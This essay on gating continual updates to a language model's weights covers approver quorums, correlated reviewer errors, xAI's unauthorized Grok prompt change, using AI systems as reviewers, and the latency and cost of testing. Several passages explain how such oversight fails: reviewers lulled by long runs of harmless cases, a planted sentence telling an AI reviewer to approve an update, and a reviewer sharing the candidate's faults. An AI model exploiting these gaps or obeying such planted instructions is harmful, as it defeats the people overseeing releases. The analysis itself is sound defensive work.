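Anthropic's more recent statements treat unauthorised change as a danger separate from theft. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals dated May 2026, the company defined security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. It planned to have central records of all critical development work by January 2027, partly to make sure that no insider, attacker or AI model had manipulated training. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal of June 2026, lists theft of a model's weights and their "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification"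 as separate critical safety incidents. That definition would not cover an engineer who skipped the quorum to release a well-meant fix, but someone with worse intentions could skip it in the same way.

### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic.

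xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. It did not disclose who had made the change, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February.

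The account comes from xAI alone. If it is accurate, the incident is an example of the bypass RAND warned about. A review rule existed, but the system accepted a change that had skipped review. If the serving system had enforced a quorum of approvals itself, it would have rejected the new prompt.

Grok's weights did not change, and a prompt is much easier to inspect than weights. The incident is therefore evidence of how staff can evade a review, but weak evidence of how well reviewers can judge an update to weights. A gate that covers only weights would also have missed the change, because Grok's checkpoint would have passed every hash check that morning.

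### When both approvers make the same mistake

The figure of 0.25% for two approvers assumes that their mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that in 2% of harmful updates the shared evidence misleads both of them, perhaps because a test was faulty. Write s for this share and x for each approver's miss rate on all other harmful updates. Each approver then misses

s + (1 − s)x

of harmful updates, and both miss

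s + (1 − s)x².

Suppose two approvers each miss 5% of bad updates, including 2% that both miss because of shared errors. If their other errors are independent, each misses about 3.1% of the remaining bad updates, and both miss about 2.1% of the total. This is more than eight times the 0.25% expected if all their errors were independent. Requiring a third approver with the same shared errors lowers the joint figure only to 2.0%. Reducing the shared errors from 2% to 0.5% lowers it to 0.7%, even with two approvers who each still miss 5%. Once two approvers are required, giving them better evidence usually helps more than adding another.

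The shared errors may be much more common than 2%, because approvers see only candidates that have passed the gate's tests, so any harmful candidate that reaches them has good scores. If both approvers read only the scores, nearly all such candidates will mislead them, and their signatures will add almost no protection against honest mistakes, though requiring both still makes it harder for one person to release a file in secret. Ten people reading the test results for the sycophantic GPT-4o would have had no more reason to object than one, because none of the tests measured sycophancy.

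Approvers can reduce the chance of making the same mistakes by examining different evidence. One of CodeBot's approvers could read a sample of the training data without seeing the test results, while the other tests the model with a few questions of their own. Each should record a verdict before learning the other's, since a respected colleague's approval can make a second look seem unnecessary.

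To detect shared errors, an operator has to plant harmful candidates and count how often both approvers accept one. Checking each approver alone is not enough, because each misses 5% of harmful candidates whether or not their errors are shared. Out of 200 planted candidates, independent approvers would probably let through at most one, while approvers with the shared errors described above would let through about four. The approved store must have a list of the planted candidates' hashes and refuse those candidates even if both approvers accept them.

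### Half an hour for each update

At one update every five hours, CodeBot's operator has 4.8 to approve each day. If two approvers spend half an hour on each, the work takes

4.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 4.8 person-hours a day.

Round-the-clock approval is affordable for a company with a large product, but it requires people to work awkward hours. Keeping one approver on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. Filling two places in the quorum takes more than eight people, most of whom are waiting for the next candidate. RAND's rule for copying the weights would add an executive to the approvers if an operator applied it to every promotion, because a promotion copies new weights to the serving machines.

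In half an hour, an approver who spends ten seconds on each conversation can read 180 of the records that went into an update. If one record in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of that size has about a 16% chance of including at least one. Reading at random is therefore a poor way to look for planted data. The approver's time is better spent on records that a filter has marked as unusual, or on the updated model's answers that differ most from the current model's.

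Boredom among approvers is harder to fix than staffing problems. In the earlier example, 2% of CodeBot's candidates were harmful and the tests missed 5% of those, so the approvers would see about one harmful candidate in 980, or one every seven months. An approver who has made several hundred correct approvals in a row would nearly always have been right to approve without looking.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, usually asks the company's employees to approve any command that is not on their own list of permitted ones. Anthropic's Risk Report says that this review appears weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task, probably because almost none of the reviews turn up anything malicious, which makes employees less cautious. Most employees also let the tool change code without asking. This evidence concerns commands, so it applies only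 indirectly to releases of weights, but release approvers face the same long run of harmless cases.

Planting harmful candidates also helps here. If CodeBot's operator adds one to every 50 real candidates, an approver sees a harmful candidate about every ten days instead of every seven months, and soon learns whether it passed. RAND recommends a similar exercise at its second level, in which a security team sends employees fake phishing messages and trains those who fall for them.

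Careful case-by-case approval can be slow. After its agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of the work in its research clusters and examined each workload separately before letting it resume. It reported that the stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Those decisions concerned research jobs, not releases, but careful approval of releases is likely to take time too.

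### Approvers from outside the company

Employees share a manager, a launch date and often a financial interest in the release, so an outside approver without these ties may be more willing to refuse. The research organisation METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had also seen unpublished material when it reached this view. However, METR was reviewing an argument, and a reviewer's objection can stop a release only if the rules count it as a vote.

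Who chooses the outside reviewers also matters, since a company could pick people it expects to agree. Under version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Trust must approve the report if a decision to go ahead rests partly on how much risk Anthropic adds to what already exists.

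Reviews of this kind are too slow to cover individual updates. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Between reports, CodeBot could release 438 to 876 versions. An outside approver would be more useful for rare decisions that affect many updates, such as replacing the anchor, loosening a limit or changing the quorum. Staff could then approve each candidate under rules they cannot relax on their own. The operator should keep outsiders out of the quorum for urgent rollbacks unless they also have someone on duty at night.

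### AI systems as approvers

A language model could take over much of this work. It can read every record in an update instead of 180, it is available at any hour, and a long run of harmless candidates doesn't make it less attentive. Anthropic already uses Claude in a related role. According to its May 2025 report, Claude helps review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. By February 2026, a Claude model was also checking proposed code for common errors, security flaws and differences between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. People still reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases. Comparing the intended and actual effects of an update would suit CodeBot's gate well. If an update is meant to teach the model about one library, an AI reviewer could flag any change in how the model answers requests about malware.

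The main argument against giving such a reviewer a vote is that its errors may correlate closely with those of the other approvers and with the candidate's faults. Two copies of one model with the same instructions are effectively one approver. If the reviewer is the incumbent, or shares its origins, it may treat a fault as normal because it has the same fault. A sycophantic reviewer, for example, could easily rate flattering answers highly. A reviewer from another developer reduces this danger, though the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

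The reviewer also reads some text written by strangers. A user could put a sentence in a conversation with CodeBot that tells any AI reading it to approve the update. A model might follow that instruction, whereas a person would see it as a warning sign. The reviewer's weights must also stay fixed, because updating the reviewer through the same gate would let one candidate influence the approval of the next.

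An AI reviewer's signing key is stored on a server, and whoever administers that server can change the reviewer's instructions or use the key directly. If the AI reviewer and the administrator are the two required approvers, the administrator can release a candidate alone.

An operator can get most of the benefit of an AI reviewer by letting it block a candidate but not counting its approval towards the quorum. The reviewer can then wrongly reject a good candidate, but a bad one still needs the human approvers' agreement to pass. This safeguard works only if the approvers keep examining the evidence themselves. If two people sign after reading only the same AI summary, the shared-evidence problem returns, because an error in the summary can mislead both of them, as the faulty test could.

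## What gating costs in time, computing and outdated weights

Even if an AI system did all the reviewing in seconds, CodeBot's users would still wait for their corrections to take effect, because approval is only one of the steps between a correction and the served weights. While they wait, they get answers from older weights, and the operator pays for the machines that test the newer ones.

### From a correction to a changed answer

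The wait starts before training does, because the learner trains on batches of data. If the operator starts a training run every I hours and corrections arrive evenly, a correction waits I/2 hours on average for the next run. The average update latency is then

L = I/2 + training + saving + max(offline tests, shadow run) + canary run + approval + distribution.

The formula uses the longer of the offline tests and the shadow run because the two can run at the same time. The only risk is wasting a shadow run on a candidate that then fails the tests. The canary run can start only after both have finished.

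Other steps can partly overlap. Approvers can read the training data while the learner is running and the test results during the canary run, leaving only the final decision for the end. Serving machines can copy the candidate's files to disk early, since they won't load the files without a valid signature.

The table shows three example schedules. In each one, CodeBot receives 10 million requests a day at a steady rate, a month has 30 days, the shadow run copies all traffic, the canary gets 10% of it, and every candidate passes at the first attempt. These conditions and the length of each stage are assumptions.

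| Stage | Hourly update | Daily update | Monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the next training run | 30 minutes | 12 hours | 15 days |
| Training | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Saving and hashing | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Offline tests and shadow run | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 5 days |
| Canary run | 15 minutes | 6 hours | 7 days |
| Final approval | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 day |
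| Distribution | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Average update latency** | 77 minutes | 22.6 hours | 30 days |
| Rarest failure the canary has a 95% chance of showing | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 2.3 million |

The wait for the next training run makes up between two-fifths and just over half of the latency, and a faster gate can't shorten that wait. The hourly schedule is fast mainly because its tests are short. A failure slightly too rare for its canary to detect could affect nearly 2,900 requests a day after release.

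More machines can speed up training and offline tests, but they can't make users send requests faster. Giving the canary a larger share of traffic can collect requests sooner, though it exposes more people to common faults. Some evidence takes time to appear however many users take part, since a programmer may not delete a bad edit until the next day. A careful gate therefore takes at least as long as the canary run plus the time people need to reach a decision.

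An operator might try to get around this floor by running several candidates through the gate at once. With hourly releases and the daily schedule's six-hour canary run, six candidates would be in canary runs at any moment, with 60% of users between them. Each new training run would have to start either from the incumbent, which lacks the last several hours of learning, or from a candidate that may yet fail and pass its fault on to every successor. Once one candidate enters service, the other five have to be compared with a new incumbent. In practice, the time from the start of training to release limits how often an operator can update. On the hourly schedule it is 47 minutes, so if approvers took half an hour instead of five minutes, each update would take more than an hour.

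### Ekko's updates in 2.4 seconds

The most direct way to cut update latency is to release first and check afterwards. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chinese company Tencent did this for recommendation models that served more than a billion people a day. The paper is several years old, but it remains an unusually full account of a large service that gave up testing before release.

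Systems before Ekko saved a checkpoint, validated it and sent it to every data centre. For a model of several terabytes, saving and validating could take tens of minutes, and sending it another dozen minutes. Ekko skipped the checkpoint and the validation. Its training servers changed the weights continuously, and the machines in each data centre fetched the changed values from one another rather than from one central source. This worked because only about 3% of the weights changed per hour on average. Across 4,600 servers in six data centres, holding 40 terabytes of weights, a change reached every copy 2.4 seconds after a training server committed it. This excludes the time spent collecting data and computing the update.

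Instead of using a gate, Ekko served the newest weights to nearly all users and, in a reversal of the usual canary test, sent less than 1% of traffic to a baseline model trained on data several minutes older. Software compared the two on measures such as viewing time and classified the newest weights as healthy, corrupted or uncertain. If they were corrupted, it sent users to a healthy model and began a rollback. Separate "witness" servers sped up the rollback by keeping recent changes in a log and applying them only after the software had judged them healthy.

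Sima and colleagues tested the rollback on a production model by having Ekko restore the weights from one minute earlier. Ekko rewrote only what had changed since then and finished in 6.4 seconds, whereas reloading a full checkpoint took 1,157 seconds. But they started the rollback themselves, without giving the model a harmful update. The 6.4 seconds also exclude the time needed to collect the measurements and to make copies of the model consistent again. The experiment therefore shows how fast Ekko could repair a known fault, but not how long a billion people might be using a bad model before the software detected the problem.

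Comparison with the baseline is also poor at detecting slow changes, because the baseline learns from the same users a few minutes later. A fault that builds up over weeks, such as CodeBot's weakening refusals, would appear in both models, and the comparison would show little difference. Comparing the updated model with a fixed anchor would catch this kind of fault.

Sima and colleagues ran a 15-day A/B test on a short-video service to measure the benefit of fresher models. Two groups each received 1% of the traffic, and one group's model got its training data 20 minutes late. The group with the fresher model was recommended 3.82% more videos that were less than an hour old and spent 1.68% more time browsing. The share of its users who clicked on comments was 2.17% higher, and the share who swiped past videos was 1.30% lower. These are large effects for a recommendation service. In another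 test, the researchers cut the network capacity for updates by 92%. The most important changes still arrived quickly when Ekko sent them first. Without that ordering, the number of fresh videos recommended fell by 2.32%.

### Meta's partial updates and shorter checks

*QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of Meta's largest recommendation models lost more accuracy with each hour without an update, and more than 0.6% after seven hours. Meta's engineers try to keep such losses below 0.01%, so the loss after seven hours was over 60 times that threshold.

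The model was too large to send out in full every few minutes, and training changed 58% of it within ten minutes. QuickUpdate sends only 5% of the rows in the model's tables every ten minutes. It picks the rows where a running average of recent training changes has shifted most since the last update. Every six hours it sends the full model to correct the drift. Accuracy loss stayed under 0.01% over six hours, and the method used less than a thirteenth of the network capacity that full updates every ten minutes would need.

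Partial updates are hard to gate because they leave the serving machines with a mixture of new and old rows that no training run produced. QuickUpdate also changes the rows while the model is answering requests, so for a while two users can get answers from different mixtures. Matam and colleagues found this harmless and even useful for accuracy, since loading 30% of the weights already brought 54% of the benefit. A gate could still handle partial updates by applying each one to a copy of the served weights, then testing and hashing the result, but the serving machines would have to switch to that result all at once.

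Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes how the company shortened its publishing delay, the time a trained model takes to reach the serving machines. In 2021–2022 the delay was three to six hours. Better distribution cut it to one or two hours for some important models, and partial updates cut it to 10–30 minutes. Since 2024 Meta has sent individual pieces of a model as soon as training changes them, with a delay of about a minute.

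Once distribution was that fast, checking took up most of the time in any release that Meta tested thoroughly. Meta lets the teams that own its models choose among three levels of checking.

| Check before release | How the update enters service | Where Meta uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of minutes on the main measures | 10% of machines for 15 minutes, then the rest | Full new versions |
| A few minutes | All at once, or in two stages with a one-minute pause | Some partial updates |
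| Basic sanity checks | Immediately, with fast detection and rollback | Other partial updates |

Meta says that the fastest option assumes failures are rare and cost less than real-time updates gain over time.

That assumption is much easier to defend for recommendations than for a language model. A new video needs its own row of weights before the system can recommend it well, so a delay of a few minutes immediately makes recommendations worse. CodeBot can use retrieval to read about a new library without updating its weights. Its faults can also take much longer to appear than a bad recommendation does. Ekko's results are therefore a poor guide to how much CodeBot's users would gain from weights that were 20 minutes fresher, and rollback is probably less safe for CodeBot's operator to rely on than those results suggest.

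Language models are also less suited to mixing versions of the weights. While writing an answer, a model stores intermediate results for the text so far, and results computed with old weights may not fit new ones. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that clears this store whenever new weights arrive, so that it never combines results from two versions. The recommendation systems' methods for sending updates quickly do carry over to language models, as does Meta's experience that checking becomes the slow part once sending is fast.

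### Moving a trillion weights in seconds

Figures from 2025 and 2026 suggest the same is true of language models. They come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which one group of machines trains a model while another uses its latest weights to generate practice answers. The second group runs the same kind of software that serves users, so the times are a reasonable guide to how long it takes to load an approved candidate within one data centre.

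LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares ways of sending Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights that takes up about a terabyte. Sending the weights through files on disk takes several minutes. Broadcasting them from a few training machines takes 53 seconds and sends each receiver a lot of data it doesn't need. When every training machine sends each receiver only the part that receiver needs, directly into memory, the update takes 7.2 seconds. A model with 9 billion weights takes about 0.7 seconds with either of the last two methods.

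Other teams have transferred weights faster. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, moved a model of the same size from 256 training chips to 128 serving chips in about 1.2 seconds. Most of that time went to assembling weights that the training machines had stored in pieces and waiting for slower machines. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used serving program, reports 7.5 seconds for Kimi K2 in a more precise number format.

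The network is rarely the limit. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) calculates the shortest possible transfer time for a 1.6-terabyte model. Each of 32 receiving chips needs 50 gigabytes and has a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the transfer must take at least about one second. The company's old method took 86.1 seconds and its new one took 9.3. Three to six of those 9.3 seconds could be spent waiting for the receiving processes to agree to pause. Checking for that agreement more often cut the total to 3.9 seconds. These are the company's own measurements, and it had not yet established whether the extra checks slow down ordinary serving. The preprint *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports updates of 15–18 seconds for a smaller model, although sending the data over the network needed only about 0.7 seconds. Gathering, converting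 and loading the weights took far longer.

Starting a new server is slower than updating a running one. NVIDIA says its software can copy DeepSeek-V4 Pro to a new server in under ten seconds, but the server still needs 1 minute 44 seconds before it is ready, down from eight minutes. That delay matters for a blue-green deployment, which prepares a second set of servers before switching traffic to them.

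Distance matters more than size once the serving machines are in other regions. At 800 megabits a second, which is fast for a link between data centres, a terabyte takes nearly three hours. Sending only the changes helps a great deal here. The preprint *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that a single step of reinforcement learning changed fewer than 1.1% of the stored weights in models with 8 billion to 671 billion of them. Models usually store each weight with only two or three significant digits, so many small changes vanish in rounding. If a share ρ of the weights changes, and each changed weight needs two bytes for its value and four for its position, the update is smaller than the full model by a factor of

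2 / (6ρ) = 1 / (3ρ),

or about 33 when ρ is 1%. Compression raised the factor to 60–101. In another preprint, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the factor was 79, which would cut the three hours to about two minutes. A candidate that has trained for hundreds of steps will usually differ from the incumbent in more weights than this, so an update gate would save less.

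Cursor already sends its weights between continents this way. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company uploads the differences to ordinary cloud storage after every training step, and groups of machines in the United States and Europe rebuild the new weights from them.

Transfer therefore accounts for little of a gated update's latency. Cutting distribution from five minutes to five seconds would reduce the latency of CodeBot's hourly schedule from 77 minutes to 72 and make almost no difference to the others.

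The fastest methods can weaken the gate. In Licker and colleagues' system, the training machines write directly into the serving chips' memory without involving the serving machines. An update gate denies the learner this write access. Prime Intellect's receivers instead read the weights from the sender's memory, and an operator could restrict them to reading from a machine that holds only approved versions.

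Signature checks would also take longer than these transfers. At the rate that Sigstore reported, one machine would need over three minutes to hash Prime Intellect's 1.6 terabytes, about 50 times as long as moving them. If the four machines that received the model each hashed a quarter of it, they could finish in under a minute. They would have to hash the weights before loading them, because Prime Intellect's software reduces the weights' precision as it loads them, and the hashes would no longer match.

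### The price of testing every candidate

A shadow run that copies all traffic doubles the computing while it lasts, because two models answer every request. On the hourly schedule it lasts ten minutes in every hour and adds about 17% to CodeBot's total computing for answers. On the monthly schedule it lasts five days in every 30 and adds the same share, and on the daily schedule it adds about 8%. Running a second copy of the incumbent, to measure how much the answers vary by chance, doubles these figures. The operator also needs enough machines to handle the extra load at busy times, or has to wait for a quiet period. Copying a tenth of the traffic adds a tenth as much computing per hour but takes ten times as long to reach the same number of requests. A canary run adds little computing because only one model answers each request.

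Evaluation suites cost more as updates become more frequent. Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote talk on models that keep learning, argued that current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually. She gave no prices, but a rough calculation shows the problem. Wu and colleagues needed about 59,000 questions to have a good chance of recognising an improvement of two percentage points. Suppose the gate puts these to the candidate, the incumbent and the anchor, each answer uses 2,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $5. One candidate then costs

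59,000 × 3 × 2,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $1,770.

| | Candidates a year | Automatic tests | With $20,000 of expert testing each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | $21,000 | $261,000 |
| Daily | 365 | $646,000 | $7.9 million |
| Hourly | 8,760 | $15.5 million | $191 million |

The last column assumes that five experts each spend a 40-hour week on every candidate at $100 an hour. Hourly updates would then require 1.75 million hours of skilled work a year, which would be a bigger obstacle than the money. The automatic tests in the table cover only one kind of behaviour, and programming tasks in which the model uses tools can take far more than 2,000 tokens each. But an operator with its own machines may pay much less than $5 per million tokens.

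Chan asked her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company had its own model, updated every minute. Together they would produce about 263 million candidates a year, and testing them all at $1,770 each would cost about $465 billion. The companies would need far cheaper tests or would have to leave most updates untested. Cursor's training system already moves chips to a separate evaluation service only for the training steps the company wants to evaluate.

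One kind of test that Chan suggested needs fewer resources because it checks for consistency instead of correct answers. Traffic laws may change from year to year, but a self-driving car should obey them in the same way by day and by night. CodeBot's operator could similarly check that the model still refuses a request when it is translated, or that two wordings of a question lead to equally secure code. These tests don't need new correct answers whenever a library changes. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass, and Chan considered such tests probably insufficient on their own. She also listed as an open problem the need for fast evaluations that use few resources and that a model does not simply learn to pass.

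### What users lose while a candidate waits

The most visible effect of delay is outdated knowledge. Suppose a popular library changes, and one CodeBot request in 1,000 now gets code that no longer works, which makes 10,000 bad answers a day. If the first useful corrections arrive at once, then at the average latency about 535 bad answers get through on the hourly schedule, 9,400 on the daily one and 300,000 on the monthly one. Even on the monthly schedule, a saved note about the library could prevent most of these answers within minutes. Delay does more harm for skills that are hard to write down, such as judging which of several working solutions a programmer would prefer.

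Gating also forces the learner to use data from an older model. On the daily schedule, a new version enters service 10.6 hours after its training began. The next run uses a full day of conversations, so about 44% of them come from the version before the one the learner is now changing. The share is 50% on the monthly schedule and 78% on the hourly one, where the gate takes up most of the hour. However, consecutive hourly versions differ less, so their data may still be more useful.

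Whether outdated weights matter depends on the data. Correct code written by a user is correct whichever model made the mistake. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive because it judges the model's own answers. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Meta and Harvard, explains that the machines writing practice answers can either wait for the newest weights, which leaves expensive chips idle, or continue with older ones. In one production system, chips spent up to 27% of the time stalled on weight transfer. A gated service can't make its users wait, so it always has to learn from answers produced by older weights.

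The learner can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers that the current model is more likely to produce than the older one was. If the older model had a 10% chance of writing a certain answer and the current one has a 20% chance, the answer counts double. Jiang and colleagues point out that such corrections bring their own difficulties in estimation and tuning. They also become unreliable when the two models differ a lot, because a few answers can then receive very large weights.

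Delay is hardest to justify when a known fault stays in service while its repair goes through the gate. The operator can start work on the repair without waiting for the next scheduled run, but on the daily schedule the tests, canary run and approval still take 8.5 hours. If the fault spoils 10,000 answers a day, that delay adds about 3,500 spoiled answers compared with an immediate release.

An immediate release has its own expected cost. Write h for the number of bad answers a day from the known fault and D for the delay in days. Let p be the chance that the repair introduces a new fault, H the number of bad answers a day from that new fault, and R the number of days before the operator notices and reverses it. Skipping the gate leads to fewer bad answers on average only if

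h × D > p × H × R.

If 2% of repairs introduce a fault that spoils 100,000 answers a day, the right-hand side is 2,000 × R. Skipping the gate then looks better only if the operator would notice the fault within about 1.8 days. Ekko and Meta's fastest option rely on a short R. CodeBot's operator could do the same for a repair that might cause crashes, but not for one that might introduce a security hole, where R could be six months.

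## Which updates need the full gate

An operator that releases hundreds of versions a year can't decide separately for each one whether waiting or releasing would do more harm, so it needs a standing rule for which updates go through every test, the canary run and the quorum. It could put every update through the full gate, match the checks to each update's size or risk, release updates immediately and rely on monitoring and rollback, or keep the weights fixed and have the system store what it learns as readable text.

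### Three rules for changes to the weights

The best argument for putting every update through the full gate is that nobody has to judge in advance which updates are harmless. That judgement is hard, since one gradient step on harmless data can make a specially prepared model stop refusing. A single rule also prevents a hurried engineer or an intruder from classifying a dangerous change as exempt. Full gating works less well when updates are frequent. CodeBot's hourly schedule leaves 15 minutes for the canary run and five for approval, so its "full" gate includes only the tests that fit into an hour. The operator can restore the longer tests by updating monthly, but users then wait 30 days for their corrections.

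A graded gate would let the operator approve an update about one library after automatic tests and a short canary run, and reserve the week of expert testing for updates that could affect refusals. Experts' time, the scarcest resource in the gate, would then be spent on the updates where a mistake would do the most harm. But the operator has to assign the grade before running the tests that would show whether it was right. Errors also accumulate over many updates approved with little testing, and any threshold gives engineers a reason to split a large update into smaller ones that fall below it.

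Immediate release suits a service whose faults appear within minutes and are easy to reverse, such as Tencent's Ekko, which released recommendation weights before validating them. Testing first would mostly have added delay. Immediate release suits CodeBot less well, because rollback doesn't undo harm already done and requires an exact saved copy of the old weights. The preprint *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) argues, in a proof sketch, that anyone without such a copy must solve a very hard search problem to recover the old weights from the new ones. An operator that trains the served weights in place can therefore return only to its last saved copy, however good its monitoring is.

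### What makes an update small

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to which updates need the full gate. In the preprint *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. They used reinforcement learning. Training on written examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. A limit on the size of the update file would therefore severely restrict some training methods and barely affect others.

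Counting changed weights is no better. In *RL's Razor*, also a preprint, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning seemed to change few weights only because a coarse number format rounded small changes away. In a finer format, the updates were no longer sparse, and the trained models performed identically.

The same researchers ran a small experiment to test how well several measures of an update's size predicted forgetting. They trained a network on pictures of digits and clothing, trained it further on digits alone, and recorded how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

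| Measure of the update's size | Variation in forgetting that it explains |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes in the weights | 34% |
| Changes in the weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 58% |
| Sum of the changes in the network's internal activity | 52% |
| Change in the outputs (KL divergence) | 96% |

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the old model gives each possible answer y the probability p(y) and the new one gives it q(y), the divergence is

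KL = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ).

This measure is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it only on the new task, so an operator could compute it without listing everything the model used to do well.

The result is weaker for language models, where the same measure explained 71% of the variation. The preprint *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the comparison on two 7- and 8-billion-weight models. Larger divergence came with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation rested on only six trained models. Divergence is more dependable as a sign that training has gone badly wrong. In another preprint, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most runs across 48 ways of fine-tuning produced a divergence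 of 0.02–0.3 per token, and the Mistral model's helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3.

Distance in weights is still somewhat useful near the starting point. *STABLE: A Continual Learning Optimizer with Adaptive Drift Control*, a 2026 preprint unrelated to Hoy and Celik's gate of the same name, reports that scores on old tasks changed gradually while training stayed within a fixed distance of the earlier solution.

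For a gate, a guarantee would be better than a correlation, and *TMS* (2026) proves one. If a test scores answers between 0 and 1, then

|change in average score| ≤ average of √(2 KL),

where the KL divergence covers the whole answer to each test question. To guarantee a change of less than one percentage point on every question by this formula, the operator would need a divergence below 0.00005. Fine-tuning that moves a model by 0.02 per token would add up to about 2 over a 100-token answer. The formula then permits a change of 2 on a scale that ends at 1, which is no limit at all.

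The guarantee also applies only to the questions on which the operator measured the divergence. Suppose CodeBot refuses a certain malware request 95% of the time before an update and 90% after it. Harmful answers have doubled, yet the divergence between the old and new behavior on that request is only 0.017. If one request in 1,000 is like this and nothing else changes, the average divergence over all requests is 0.000017, too small for any operator to notice.

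This is the case for measuring behaviour directly. The preprint *RADE* (2026) defines the drift between two versions as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes:

D = Pr( g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ).

Here g gives the type of outcome a version chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In the earlier shadow-run example, CodeBot's candidate and incumbent disagreed about whether to refuse 600 of 100,000 requests, so D was 0.6%. Someone should examine those 600 requests, but a D above zero doesn't mean the update is bad. D misses any change within an outcome type. If the candidate answers a request with insecure code where the incumbent wrote secure code, both versions have answered and D stays the same, so the operator also needs to score the answers.

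Only this last kind of measurement concerns what users receive, and it requires running the candidate. Operators therefore can't exempt small updates from testing, because they have to test an update to know whether it is small. They can give every candidate the same short test and use the result to decide how much more testing it needs.

### Regions where old results still hold

An exception would be an update that provably keeps a tested property, as in Scrivens's ball of safe weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, a preprint, look for the largest connected region T around the current weights such that

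for every θ in T, the average of φ(θ) over the task's examples ≤ δ,

where φ is a score for bad behaviour, such as the error rate on the old task, and δ is the highest acceptable value. If training leaves the region, the system moves the weights back to a point inside it. The proof doesn't depend on the new data or the training method, so even a malicious dataset couldn't push the score past δ. Finding the exact region is intractable, so the method settles for simpler shapes such as boxes, in which each weight has its own permitted interval. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does the same for programs that learn by reinforcement, clipping every weight to its interval after each update.

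Unlike a limit on distance, such a region would justify skipping a test, but only the test of that property. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried the method on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adaptation to other languages. They calculate the region from a finite sample, so there is some probability that it is wrong. The property is also an average, so CodeBot could keep its average refusal rate within the limit while failing completely on one rare and dangerous kind of request.

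### In-Cell Learning and the unchanged file

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, a preprint in its third version since 1 September, also confine each weight to an interval, but they choose the interval to protect a file. Developers often release a model in a 4-bit format, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes, together with a scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose a weight's code stands for 0.20 and the neighbouring codes for 0.10 and 0.30. Any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20, and that interval is the weight's cell. The method trains a correction that moves the weight inside the cell:

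served weight = 0.20 + 0.049 × tanh(z).

Training adjusts z. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, and 0.049 is the distance to the edge of the cell minus a margin of 1% of the cell's width, so the served weight still rounds to 0.20 whatever value training gives z. The corrections go into a separate file, which takes up 0.1–0.4 gigabytes for models with 27–31 billion weights. The released file doesn't change, so deleting the corrections file restores the original model exactly.

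Liu and colleagues prove that weights inside their cells always round back to the released codes if the scales stay fixed and the number format is precise enough. The proof covers the file but not the model's behaviour. They also derive a formula for how far the outputs can drift, but its practical version underestimated the measured drift by a factor of 16 to 383, and they advise against using it to certify anything.

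Their experiments confirm that cells can hold new knowledge. The method taught published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models 83–99% of a set of real facts. In two runs of six successive updates to a model with 8 billion weights, all 6.9 billion weights they checked rounded back to their released codes each time. Two long runs on a smaller model each ended with one weight outside its cell.

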